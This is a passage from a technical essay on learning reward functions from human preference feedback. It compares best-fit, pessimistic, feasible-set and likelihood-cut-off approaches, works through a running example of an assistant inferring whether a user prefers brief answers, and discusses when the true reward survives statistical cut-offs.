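r(a\*) − r(â) ≤ [r(a\*) − r̂(a\*)] + [r̂(â) − r(â)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the fit underrates the best action, and the second is the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Neither is an average over the training data, so *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the greedy system's regret by the largest error over all candidate actions. The second bracket is more troublesome because a search for high fitted rewards tends to find overrated actions.

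The problem gets worse when there are more actions to choose from. If ten actions with reward 0 are each compared once with the best action, the chance that at least one of them is labelled better is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%. So the greedy system will almost certainly pick a bad action, even though most of the ten labels are probably correct. Researchers who train language models against a learned reward call the resulting decline in true quality over-optimisation.

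A pessimistic system mostly avoids the second kind of error. If its set of hypotheses includes the true one, the lowest score any of them gives an action can't exceed the action's true reward, so only the system's uncertainty about the best action matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023) proves a similar guarantee for people who plan several steps ahead, for which the data need to cover only the best course of action. Without that coverage, pessimism has no guarantee either.

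A learned reward can also look fine until someone uses it to train a new agent. McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that earlier work mostly judged learned rewards by the performance of the agent trained alongside them. They found failures when they reused learned rewards to train agents from scratch. A likely reason is that a new agent tries things the first one never did, and nobody had given feedback on them.

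### When every comparison agrees

If the assistant's user had picked the brief answer all ten times, the likelihood of a reward difference d between brief and thorough answers would be

(1 / (1 + e^(−d)))¹⁰.

This is 0.35 for d = 2.2 and 0.90 for d = 4.6, and it keeps rising towards 1 as d grows, so no finite difference fits best. The list of five hypotheses doesn't show this because its most extreme member gives "brief" only a 0.9 chance.

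Statisticians have long known about this problem. A finite answer requires a chain of wins from every item to every other, a condition that *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) traces to a 1957 paper by Ford. An item that has won all its comparisons breaks the chain, and *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) notes that its fitted reward diverges to infinity. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes the same failure as fitted probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and uses graph theory to analyse such data anyway. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) shows, for arbitrary patterns of comparison, that the existence and accuracy of a finite estimate depend on which pairs people compare and on how one-sided the true preferences are.

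A fitted probability of 1 means the assistant is certain, after ten choices, that this user will never want a thorough answer. But a user who wants brevity only 90% of the time would produce the same record in about 35% of sessions. A cut-off of 1/8 would instead keep every reward difference above about 1.46, which corresponds to at least a 0.81 chance of choosing "brief". The set has no upper limit, which is reasonable because the record contains no evidence for one.

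Datasets for language models probably contain many such cases. A pair of answers often gets only one label, and a network flexible enough to score each answer separately can fit every label. Developers usually prevent infinite rewards by limiting the size of the weights, but the fitted difference in reward between two answers may then be as large as the limit permits. In that case, its size reflects the developers' choice of limit more than the user's preferences.

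Infinite rewards also break the simplest form of pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from each fitted reward, because subtracting a finite penalty from an infinite reward changes nothing. In a simulation with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 actions, Zhu and colleagues found that the penalised version failed along with ordinary maximum likelihood, and they suspect that unbounded rewards were the cause. They ran only one random seed, so this is weak evidence, but the arithmetic supports it. A set of hypotheses defined by relative likelihood avoids this problem because it doesn't measure distance from an infinite estimate. After the misleading label in the three-action example, a cut-off of 1/8 keeps the hypotheses that favour the third action, but also those in which the first action is better by up to 1.95.

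Many developers avoid the worst of this by stopping training early. Ouyang and colleagues observed that a reward model's fit to new data can get worse after one pass through the training set. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all rewards start equal, a single training step makes each action's reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-action example, the first action has about 460 more wins than losses and the third has at most one more, so the greedy system picks correctly. But the rule favours whatever people compare most often. An action that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons would rank above one that won nine of ten, because its wins exceed its losses by 200 rather than 8.

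Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, gradually replaces each label with a blend of the old label and the model's current prediction. For a rarely compared pair, the label drifts to fifty-fifty before the reward changes much, while for a common pair the model learns the reward first. The method did better than maximum likelihood in the simulation, but it still depends on stopping training in time. The only fixed point of their equations has equal rewards and a fifty-fifty label, so even well-supported preferences would fade if training continued indefinitely.

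### Hypotheses dropped too early

So far the system has fitted all its data at once. A system that learns as it goes can also make a mistake by deleting hypotheses along the way. Suppose two of the user's three "thorough" choices happen to come first.

| Chance of picking brief | γ after two thorough choices | γ after all ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.215 |
| 0.7 | 0.111 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.439 |
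| 0.3 | 0.605 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.00003 |

After two choices, the 0.7 hypothesis has a likelihood of 0.3² = 0.09 and the 0.1 hypothesis has 0.9² = 0.81, so the γ of the 0.7 hypothesis is 0.09/0.81, or about 0.11. If the system deletes every hypothesis with a γ below 1/8, it loses both hypotheses on which the user prefers brevity. Seven of the remaining eight choices are for "brief", which eventually eliminates the 0.3 and 0.1 hypotheses as well. The system ends up certain that the user has no preference, even though the 0.7 hypothesis, which it deleted after the second choice, fits all ten choices best.

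A best-fit system that deleted the other hypotheses would do even worse, because after two choices it would keep only the 0.1 hypothesis, whose γ on the full record is 0.00003.

The order of the choices shouldn't matter here, because all five hypotheses treat them as independent, but deleting hypotheses along the way makes it matter. It also makes the system more likely to delete the true hypothesis, which has to pass the test after every choice instead of once at the end. For a user whose true chance of picking "brief" is 0.7, a system that trims at 1/8 after each of ten choices, and never restores anything, deletes the true hypothesis about 15% of the time. If it trims once using the full record, it does so only about 4% of the time.

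Recomputing from the full record avoids the problem. With a short list of hypotheses, this takes very little computation and memory, because the system only has to store one running likelihood for each hypothesis, including those it currently ignores. With a neural network, the system has to keep the old comparisons and train on them again.

But recomputing can't supply comparisons that nobody made. If the assistant decides early that the user wants brevity and then shows only brief answers, it will get no further evidence about thorough ones. Its best fit may therefore be wrong even if it has kept all the feedback it received.

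### The case for best fit

Keeping only the best fit remains popular partly because the developer has to train just one network. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the uncertainty of a neural network's rewards can be difficult and take a lot of computation, which limits the practical use of pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes a similar problem in systems that collect feedback as they learn. These systems can encourage exploration by adding a bonus for uncertain answers, but calculating the bonus usually takes a lot of computation. The paper proves that greedy methods can learn efficiently without it.

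An AI that keeps only the best-fitting hypothesis can also learn very quickly when the data are good. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) studies the regret from choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward. Kang assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, and that under every candidate the best answer to each question beats all others by at least a fixed margin. The expected regret then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so each tenfold reduction takes about the same number of extra comparisons.

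The proof works because the best answer leads by a margin, so a slightly wrong fitted reward still ranks it first and the regret is zero. A hypothesis that ranks a wrong answer first must differ from the truth by at least some fixed amount, which makes its predictions of people's choices worse by at least some fixed amount. The chance that a random sample fails to show this difference falls exponentially as the sample grows.

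Kang's conclusions differ so much from those of Zhu and colleagues because the two papers assume different data. In Kang's setting, the language model generates the answers that people compare, so any answer the system might later choose has a fixed chance of appearing in each comparison. In the online version, after each round, the system refits its reward to all the data collected so far. A penalty for straying from the original model also ensures that each answer keeps at least e^(−2ηB) times its original probability, where B is the largest possible reward and η sets how strongly the system follows the reward. The total regret then stays bounded however long the system runs.

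These conditions are demanding. An answer that the original model gives once in a million attempts has a fixed chance of appearing, but it could take millions of comparisons before the exponential rate helps. The margin also has to hold for every candidate reward, which excludes the hypothesis that the user has no preference. Kang defends the margin as a restriction to cases where the best answer is noticeably better than the rest, which seems reasonable for a factual question with one good answer but less so for a choice between two good summaries.

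Keeping only the best-fitting hypothesis is also harmless when the other plausible hypotheses would lead to the same choice. A cut-off of 1/8 keeps three hypotheses after the original ten choices. For a question about train times, a brief answer is better under two of them and just as good as the alternative under the third. It therefore has no regret under any of them, and an assistant loses nothing by considering only the 0.7 hypothesis. For a medical question, however, the brief answer has a regret of 2.2 under the twin of the 0.7 hypothesis. An assistant that had kept only the 0.7 hypothesis would have no sign of this possible regret.

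## When does keeping every consistent reward hypothesis say nothing?

An assistant that kept every hypothesis would still have the twin of the 0.7 hypothesis on its list when the first medical question arrived. This is the attraction of the keep-all policy, but how much the policy keeps depends on how the system turns feedback into constraints. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect the usual constraints that define a feasible set. A comparison requires the preferred course of events to earn at least as much total reward as the other. If a person demonstrates a task and the system assumes that they did it optimally, the feasible set is

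{r : J(π_E; r) = max J(π; r) over all policies π}.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, π_E is the demonstrator's policy, and J(π; r) is the expected total reward of π under r. Each new piece of feedback adds a constraint, so it can shrink the set of consistent reward hypotheses but not enlarge it.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised the set of rewards consistent with demonstrations in 2000. This set always contains the constant rewards, which give every action the same reward in every situation. Under a constant reward, all policies have the same total, so whatever the demonstrator did was optimal. A constant reward also fits any comparison of two equally long clips, by scoring them as a tie.

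*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that people have read too much into this example. Under maximum-entropy models, which assume that people act somewhat randomly but favour better actions, a constant reward can't explain purposeful behaviour. For the assistant's user, a constant reward is the no-preference hypothesis, and its γ would fall to about 1/3,700 if the user picked the brief answer 70 times out of 100. But this evidence only makes the hypothesis less likely, and the keep-all policy ignores how unlikely a hypothesis is.

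### A set that never shrinks and a set that shrinks too far

Under the Bradley–Terry model, any finite difference in reward gives both choices a nonzero probability, so no finite record rules out any hypothesis. After those 100 choices, the 0.1 hypothesis has a γ of about 10⁻⁴⁵, yet the keep-all policy counts it as fully as the best-fitting hypothesis. Even after a million choices, the predicted chance of "brief" on an everyday question would range from 0.1 to 0.9. The set always contains the true hypothesis if it was on the original list, but the set is uninformative because feedback never shrinks it.

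Hard constraints cause the opposite problem. Suppose the system treats each of the user's ten choices as proof that the chosen style is at least as good as the other, and assumes that the difference in reward between the brief and thorough styles is the same for every question. The seven brief choices require the difference to be zero or more, and the three thorough ones require it to be zero or less. Only zero satisfies both, so the system concludes that the user has no preference. It would conclude the same from one thorough choice among a hundred brief ones. If the system let the difference vary from question to question, some reward function would fit any set of choices, but the system could infer nothing about an eleventh question from the first ten.

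Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, study a method that cuts away every reward function that contradicts a batch of comparisons. They prove that the true reward survives all the cuts if every label is correct, but that one false label removes it permanently. If 1% of labels are false, the true reward has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 comparisons and practically no chance of surviving 1,000. So as data accumulate, the set of remaining rewards gets smaller and looks more precise, but it is less likely to contain the true reward.

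Their remedy is to assume a maximum share of false labels in each batch and exclude only the reward hypotheses that contradict more labels than that. With a limit of 30%, the user's ten choices exclude every hypothesis on which the user prefers thorough answers, because each contradicts seven labels. The hypotheses on which the user prefers brief answers stay, because each contradicts only three. A limit of 20% would leave only the no-preference hypothesis, and a limit of 70% would exclude nothing. In simulated robot-control tasks, the method did at least about as well as existing ones when the labels were correct, and much better when many were wrong.

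But the limit has to hold in every batch. If 10% of labels are false and the system allows two false labels in each batch of ten, about 7% of batches will exceed the limit, and the true reward will survive twenty batches only about 23% of the time. With two batches of 100 and the same 20% limit, it would survive more than 99% of the time. If all labels are equally likely to be wrong, the number of labels a hypothesis contradicts also determines its likelihood. A conservative cut is then a likelihood cut-off, except that the researchers fix the limit in advance instead of setting it relative to the best-fitting hypothesis.

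### Planning for the worst reward in the set

A system with a feasible set still has to do something with it. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most methods pick an arbitrary member and act as if it were the true reward, with no estimate of how badly this could turn out. They propose choosing the output x that solves

min over x of [ max over feasible r of L(r, x) ],

where L(r, x) is the loss from x if r is the true reward. When x is a policy, L can be its regret, which gives the rule known as minimax regret. The value of the solution is the smallest loss that the system can guarantee, and Lazzati and Metelli call it the uninformativeness of the feedback. It depends on the task as well as the feedback, so the same comparisons can be informative for one purpose and uninformative for another.

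They illustrate this with a simulated three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. A simulated person, Alice, values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The system has to estimate how much she prefers a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left, and the correct answer is 0.39. It receives one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between single drives. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, searches for the lowest and highest answers that any feasible reward allows, which are −0.62 and 1.02. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint of that range, 0.2, and the uninformativeness is half the range's width, 0.82.

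The guess was off by only 0.19. A system that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been off by 1.64, so the robust method halves the largest possible error, to 0.82. But the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which driver Alice prefers. The bound is useful to somebody who can tolerate an error of 0.82, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the drivers.

Constant rewards affect this kind of estimate more than they affect decisions. If a constant reward is feasible, the range must include zero, because that reward values the two drivers equally. The feedback can then establish that one driver is at least as good as the other, but not that it is better. Constant rewards do no harm when the system chooses an action, because no action has any regret under them.

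A feasible set can also be informative even if its rewards disagree about the best action. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two feasible rewards. The values below use a gap of 0.1 between the top two actions under the second reward.

| Action | First reward | Second reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| a2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This feedback would fail a stricter test that requires the same action to be optimal under every feasible reward. But a1 loses at most 0.1, so the lack of a shared best action hardly matters. The paper suggests that an equal mixture of a1 and a2 would be better still, but this seems to be a mistake, since that mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward. Playing a2 one time in eleven helps slightly, reducing the worst-case loss from 0.1 to about 0.09.

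The problem is worse with the assistant's six hypotheses. On a question about train times, the brief answer has a regret of 2.2 under the 0.1 hypothesis, and the thorough answer has the same regret under the 0.9 hypothesis. These are the worst cases for each answer, so the rule does not favor either one. The worst-case regrets were also 2.2 before the user made any choices, so the ten choices made no difference. Comparing the bound with and without the feedback is a simple way to detect this kind of vacuity.

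Rob-ReL can also check another method's output. If a best-fit system estimated Alice's preference at 0.9, that estimate could be off by as much as 1.52, the distance to the far end of the range. The number of samples Rob-ReL needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it covers only this kind of estimation task and some closely related ones. Its guarantee also assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set, so one false label can make both the estimate and the bound wrong.

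### From membership to degree

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, argue that sorting rewards into feasible and infeasible is too crude. They imagine somebody who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and chooses the muffin. One reward function gives the muffin 0.99 and another gives it 0, while both give the cake 1 and the soup 0. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so the feasible set excludes both, although the first clearly describes this person better.

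Their alternative measures how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible result under each reward:

non-compatibility of r = max J(π; r) − J(π_E; r).

The non-compatibility is 0.01 for the first reward and 1 for the second. A system can keep every reward whose non-compatibility is at most some threshold. A threshold of zero gives the feasible set, and a higher threshold gives a larger set.

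The researchers made the change mainly because nobody can learn the feasible set efficiently when there are many possible situations, or states. Their proof uses an environment with two actions. The first has the same unknown reward θ in every state, and the second always earns 0. If the demonstrator takes the first action everywhere, any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the demonstrator takes the second action in even one state, θ has to be 0, the same collapse as with the user's ten choices. To find out which set is correct, the system has to see what the demonstrator does in every state. It therefore needs at least as many observations as there are states, which is impossible in practice for a car or a helicopter.

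This result holds even in linear environments, where a few features determine both the rewards and what happens next. The amount of data ordinary reinforcement learning needs in these environments depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Assuming the demonstrator is slightly imperfect doesn't help either, because the paper proves the same lower bound for demonstrators whose shortfall lies within a known range. The feasible set also contains infinitely many rewards, so no program could list them all.

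With compatibility, the single state where the demonstrator deviates matters only in proportion to its effect on total reward. The paper's algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes one reward function at a time and estimates both the total reward the demonstrator earned under it and the total the best policy could earn. In linear environments, the amount of data it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. It may misclassify rewards very close to the threshold, but the developer can shift the threshold to make wrongful exclusions rarer, though this makes wrongful inclusions more common.

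Compatibility is a difference in value, whereas likelihood is the probability of what the person did. If the muffin-eater chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(reward), the muffin has a probability of about 0.42 under the first reward, 0.21 under the second, and 0.33 under a constant reward.

| Reward function | Non-compatibility | γ after one muffin | γ after ten muffins |
|---|---|---|---|
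| Muffin 0.99, cake 1, soup 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Muffin 0, cake 1, soup 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

The γ values compare only these three rewards. Ten muffin choices are much stronger evidence than one. The likelihoods reflect this, but the non-compatibilities don't change. The two measures also rank the rewards differently. The constant reward is perfectly compatible with any behaviour, but its likelihood falls as the person keeps choosing muffins.

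Non-compatibility also depends on the scale of the reward. If we divide the second reward by 100, the cake is worth 0.01 and the muffin is still worth 0. The non-compatibility then falls from 1 to 0.01, the same as for the first reward. So a threshold means little without a rule that fixes the scale of the rewards.

Sometimes a system can't measure compatibility at all. Lazzati and colleagues describe a demonstrator who always takes the same action at a junction. If the other action never appears in the data, the system can't learn where it leads, even with infinite data. The demonstrator may have done as well as possible or missed a valuable alternative. The researchers therefore compute the best and worst non-compatibility across all environments consistent with the data.

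### Doing without a noise model

The case for keeping every consistent hypothesis is strongest when people make systematic mistakes that no simple noise model describes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers several demonstrators with different weaknesses. Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, so it can reward a bad habit that most of them share. The paper's method instead requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. It keeps the reward functions under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

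If the limits are correct, the true reward is never excluded, and each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues also prove that the set can get close to the right one even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as their combined strengths cover the task. A false reward will make at least one person's demonstration look worse than that person's limit allows, which is enough to exclude it.

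They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with twenty portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They scored each learned reward by how much less of it the truly optimal policy earned than the policy that maximizes it.

| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum-entropy likelihood | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Nineteen of the twenty demonstrators ignore any given portal, so a method that fits the pooled behaviour learns little from more demonstrators. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the last, the likelihood method improved from 0.594 to 0.330, but the feasible-set method improved more, from 0.428 to 0.002.

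The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic problems that required up to five tools, using demonstrators who each knew one tool. Their method preferred the correct response to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The likelihood method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% a constant reward would get. The tasks are artificial and designed around the kind of mistake the method handles well, but they show that using a poor noise model can be worse than using no noise model.

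Neither experiment shows that a system can act well on a whole feasible set. Constant rewards still satisfy all the limits, so Kim and colleagues select the reward in the set that scores the demonstrators furthest above a weak baseline policy. They also have to set a limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. In the grid experiment they used 0.1 for every demonstrator, on a scale where the shortfall can't exceed 1. A limit of 1 would exclude no rewards, and a limit below the real shortfall would exclude the true reward. If the right limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. This approach replaces an assumption about how likely mistakes are with one about how much reward they lose, which may be easier to estimate when the demonstrator is a skilled driver than when somebody is comparing two essays.

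When the constraints are reliable, keeping every consistent hypothesis can also be efficient. Xie and colleagues ask the person only about pairs on which some of the remaining rewards disagree, so either answer rules out some of those rewards. If all the answers are correct, halving the error rate takes roughly the same number of extra questions each time. Their rule would let the assistant ask a medical question immediately, because the 0.7 hypothesis and its twin disagree about it.

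### Sets of priors that never learn

Full Bayesian updating, the economists' counterpart of the keep-all policy, can fail in the same way. Suppose the assistant drops its list of hypotheses and allows the user's chance of picking "brief" to be any number from 0 to 1. A Beta prior is a distribution over such a chance, with two positive parameters, a and b. It works as if the user had made a brief choices and b thorough ones before the record began. After seven brief choices and three thorough ones, the probability that the next choice is brief is

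(a + 7) / (a + b + 10).

With a = b = 1, this is 8/12, or about 0.67. With a = 1 and b = 1,000 it is less than 0.01, and with the two values swapped it is more than 0.99. If the assistant's credal set contains all Beta priors, the bounds are therefore 0 and 1, as they were before the first choice. Although each choice updates every prior in the set, a thousand more wouldn't move the bounds, because the set always includes priors with an a or b large enough to outweigh them.

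Philosophers call this belief inertia, and *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) reports several responses to it. The statistician Peter Walley regarded it as the natural result of starting with no information. Rinard denies that total imprecision is a possible state of mind, so on her view the problem should never arise. Vallinder thinks it also affects many less extreme cases. The paper itself proposes adding a second layer of confidence about which probabilities in the set are better models. This resembles grading the hypotheses instead of treating them equally.

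Walley's own solution was to start with slightly less ignorance. His imprecise Dirichlet model fixes the total weight s = a + b and lets only the split between a and b vary. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) describes the model in detail. If t is the share of the weight that goes to "brief", the probability that the next choice is brief, after seven brief choices out of ten, is (7 + st)/(10 + s). With s = 2, it lies between 7/12 and 9/12, or 0.58 and 0.75. Before the first choice, it could be anything between 0 and 1, so the model starts with no information about the next choice but can still learn. After 70 brief choices out of 100, the range would be 0.69 to 0.71.

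The speed of learning depends on s, which the data don't determine. With s = 10, the range after ten choices would be 0.35 to 0.85, and the assistant couldn't be sure that "brief" is the likelier choice.

Piatti and colleagues prove that the model also becomes vacuous again if the observations may be wrong, however rarely. Suppose the user sometimes picks an answer by accident, and the assistant wants to predict which answer the user will really want next. Without accidents, the three thorough choices rule out a user who always wants brevity. If accidents happen 1% of the time, such a user could have produced the record by slipping three times. The credal set contains priors that put almost all their probability on this kind of user, and others that put almost all of it on the opposite kind. Updating can't shift these priors enough, so the bounds return to 0 and 1.

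By their general theorem, if every possible value of the unknown chance gives the record a probability above zero, any quantity about which the set was vacuous beforehand stays vacuous afterwards. The same condition prevents the keep-all policy from dropping any hypothesis under the Bradley–Terry model. Piatti and colleagues conclude that realistic applications need stronger initial beliefs. A likelihood-ratio cut-off like Epstein and Schneider's would also help. A prior almost certain that the user always wants brevity made these ten choices only about a thousandth as probable as the prior with a = b = 1 did, so a cut-off of 1/32 would exclude that prior.

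## How low must the cut-off be for the true reward to survive?

A likelihood cut-off lets an AI drop reward hypotheses that fit the feedback badly, but it can drop the true one too. The true hypothesis rarely fits best, because some other hypothesis usually matches the noise in the sample a little better. To choose a sensible cut-off, we need to know how much worse the true hypothesis tends to fit than the best-fitting one.

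Suppose the assistant considers every possible chance, from 0 to 1, that the user picks the brief answer, and the true chance is 0.7. In a session of ten choices, 0.7 fits best only if the user picks "brief" exactly seven times, which happens in about 27% of sessions. After eight brief choices, 0.8 fits best and the true chance has a γ of 0.77. After ten, 1 fits best and the true chance has a γ of 0.028. A cut-off of 1/8 excludes the true chance if the user picks "brief" all ten times, or three times or fewer. This happens in about 4% of sessions, so the coverage is about 96%.

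### Wilks's theorem

The statistician Samuel Wilks published a general version of this calculation in 1938. It uses the quantity −2 log γ, which, as *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* points out, is the usual likelihood-ratio statistic. If the hypotheses have d adjustable numbers, or parameters, and there is plenty of data, then for the true hypothesis

−2 log γ ≈ a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom,

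which is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables.

The argument is short when there is only one parameter. Near its peak, the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola, so a hypothesis with the value θ has

log γ(θ) ≈ −½ × I × (θ − θ̂)²,

where θ̂ is the best-fitting value and I measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. With plenty of data, the best fit misses the truth by a normally distributed error with variance 1/I. Multiplying that error by √I gives a standard normal variable, and −2 log γ of the truth is its square. With d parameters, each independent direction contributes one such square.

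Each square averages 1, so the true reward's log γ averages −d/2. Every extra parameter therefore lets the best fit gain about half a unit of log-likelihood by fitting noise. To keep the true reward 95% of the time, the cut-off has to be e^(−q/2), where q is the value the chi-square variable exceeds 5% of the time. For d = 1, q is 3.84 and the cut-off is about 0.15.

| Parameters (d) | Cut-off for 95% coverage | Median γ of the truth | Coverage at 1/8 | Coverage at 1/32 |
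|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 47% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 6% | 27% |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁷ | 3 × 10⁻²² | practically 0% | practically 0% |

Royall's benchmarks work well for one parameter, but a fixed cut-off of 1/8 is badly overconfident for ten. Suppose the assistant learns a separate preference for each of ten subjects, such as recipes, trains and medicine. The true hypothesis might fit each subject fairly well, with a γ of 0.6. But likelihoods multiply across subjects, so its overall γ would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The true reward normally has a very low relative likelihood in a flexible model, which is not a sign that it is false.

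Unlike the keep-all policy, a cut-off of 10⁻²⁷ still excludes many hypotheses when there are many comparisons. Over 10,000 comparisons, it drops any hypothesis that assigns the observed choices probabilities more than about 0.6% lower, on average, than the best-fitting hypothesis does. Over a million comparisons, that margin falls to about 0.006%. The set of kept hypotheses therefore continues to shrink as feedback arrives.

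### Where the theorem fails

Wilks's theorem needs a likelihood with a single, roughly parabolic peak and far more observations than parameters. Reward learning often violates these conditions.

Data are separable when some reward function ranks every compared pair the way the person did. No finite rewards then maximise the likelihood, as with the user who picked "brief" ten times out of ten. Suppose a person has no preference in any of 100 unrelated pairs of answers but labels each pair once, and the model has a free reward difference for each pair. The model's probability for every label can approach 1, while the true reward gives each label a probability of 1/2. The γ of the true reward is therefore 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, whatever the person chooses. This is below the table's cut-off of 10⁻²⁷ for 100 parameters, so the cut-off always excludes the true reward, and coverage is 0% instead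 of 95%.

Likelihood equivalence is less harmful, but it makes the number of parameters a misleading guide to the cut-off. A model with one preference for everyday questions and another for medical ones has two parameters. If the user has never asked a medical question, the data constrain only the first parameter, so the right cut-off is the one for d = 1. Using the cut-off for d = 2 would just make the set larger than necessary.

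Even without separation, the theorem breaks down when the number of parameters grows along with the data. Sur, Chen and Candès (2019) showed this for logistic regression, which includes the Bradley–Terry model with rewards that are weighted sums of features, in *The likelihood ratio test in high-dimensional logistic regression is asymptotically a rescaled chi-square*. When none of the features matters and the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of observations, the statistic for testing a single weight follows a chi-square distribution scaled up by a factor that grows with that fraction. A cut-off from the standard table is therefore too strict. If there are more than half as many features as observations, such data are almost always separable.

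For neural networks, it isn't clear what d should be. Many settings of the weights give the same predictions, and training rarely finds the true maximum of the likelihood. A network that memorises its training labels can give each one a probability near 1. If the better answer in each pair has a 73% chance of winning, the true reward then has a γ of about 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ after 10,000 comparisons. Stopping training early prevents most of the memorising, but then γ depends on when the developer stopped.

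### Rivals chosen before and after seeing the data

Royall's account treats a likelihood ratio of 32 as strong evidence, which may seem to conflict with these extremely low values. That account rests on a guarantee about a single rival named before seeing the data. The probability that the data favour this rival over the truth by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. Misleading evidence of strength 8 or more therefore turns up at most 12.5% of the time, and of strength 32 or more at most about 3%.

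To see why, let P be the probability that the truth gives a record and Q the probability that the rival gives it. The average of the ratio Q/P, over the records that the truth produces, is

sum of P × (Q/P) = sum of Q ≤ 1.

A ratio that is never negative and averages at most 1 can't reach k more than 1/k of the time. The proof doesn't rely on a parabola, and it holds for any number of comparisons. The actual risk is often much smaller than the bound. If the user has no preference and we name the 0.7 hypothesis as the rival, the ratio reaches 8 only when the user picks the brief option at least nine times out of ten. That happens in about 1% of sessions, while the bound is 12.5%.

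But γ compares the truth with whichever hypothesis turned out to fit best, so the rival depends on the data. The extreme case is Barnard's rival, on which things had to turn out exactly as they did. If a user has no preference, every record of ten choices has a probability of 1/1,024. Some hypothesis of Barnard's kind gives the observed record a probability of 1, so it always fits 1,024 times better than the truth. The bound doesn't apply because nobody could have named that hypothesis in advance.

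With a finite list of hypotheses, we can adjust the cut-off for the number of rivals. If the truth has m rivals, the probability that at least one of them beats it by a factor of k is at most m/k. A cut-off of 0.05/m therefore keeps the truth at least 95% of the time. The assistant's original list contains four rivals to the truth, so the cut-off is 1/80. After the original ten choices, this keeps the same four hypotheses as a cut-off of 1/32. With a million rivals, the cut-off would be 5 × 10⁻⁸.

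### Splitting the data

A developer can also restore the guarantee by choosing the rival with one part of the data and testing it on the rest. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020) developed this method in *Universal inference*. It has three steps:

1. Split the comparisons at random into two halves.
2. Fit a hypothesis to the first half by any method.
3. Keep every hypothesis whose likelihood on the second half is at least 5% of the fitted hypothesis's likelihood there.

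The fitted hypothesis is fixed before the second half of the data is used, so the chance that it makes that half more than 20 times as likely as the true reward does is at most 5%. The cut-off is therefore 0.05, regardless of the number of parameters. The method also works with separable data and with neural networks that haven't reached the maximum likelihood, but it still requires independent choices and a correct model of how people choose.

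Suppose four of the user's first five choices are "brief" and three of the last five are. The 0.7 hypothesis fits the first five best. The likelihoods of the last five choices under each hypothesis, relative to the 0.7 hypothesis, are as follows.

| Chance of picking brief | Likelihood on the second half, relative to the 0.7 hypothesis | Kept at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 | yes |
| 0.7 | 1 | yes |
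| 0.5 | 1.01 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | no |

A ratio can exceed 1 because the 0.7 hypothesis was the best fit only on the first half of the record. The 0.3 hypothesis had a γ of 0.034 on the full record, but it now survives easily because only five choices count against it.

A network that memorises the first half will usually predict the second half badly. The truth then passes the test easily, but so do many false hypotheses, so overfitting makes the set larger without making it overconfident. Even in models that meet Wilks's conditions, the set is roughly twice as wide in each direction as the one from Wilks's theorem, because splitting discards information. The set also depends on the random split. Averaging the likelihood ratios from several splits reduces this dependence and preserves the guarantee, since an average of ratios that each average at most 1 also averages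 at most 1.

The test checks one hypothesis at a time, so the developer of a reward model with billions of weights would still have to search for very different rewards that pass.

### A cut-off that depends on the size of the reward class

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use all the comparisons and lower the cut-off to allow for the number of rivals. In their setting, people compare pairs of trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions. The system chooses a class of reward functions, finds the best fit r̂ and keeps every r in the class with

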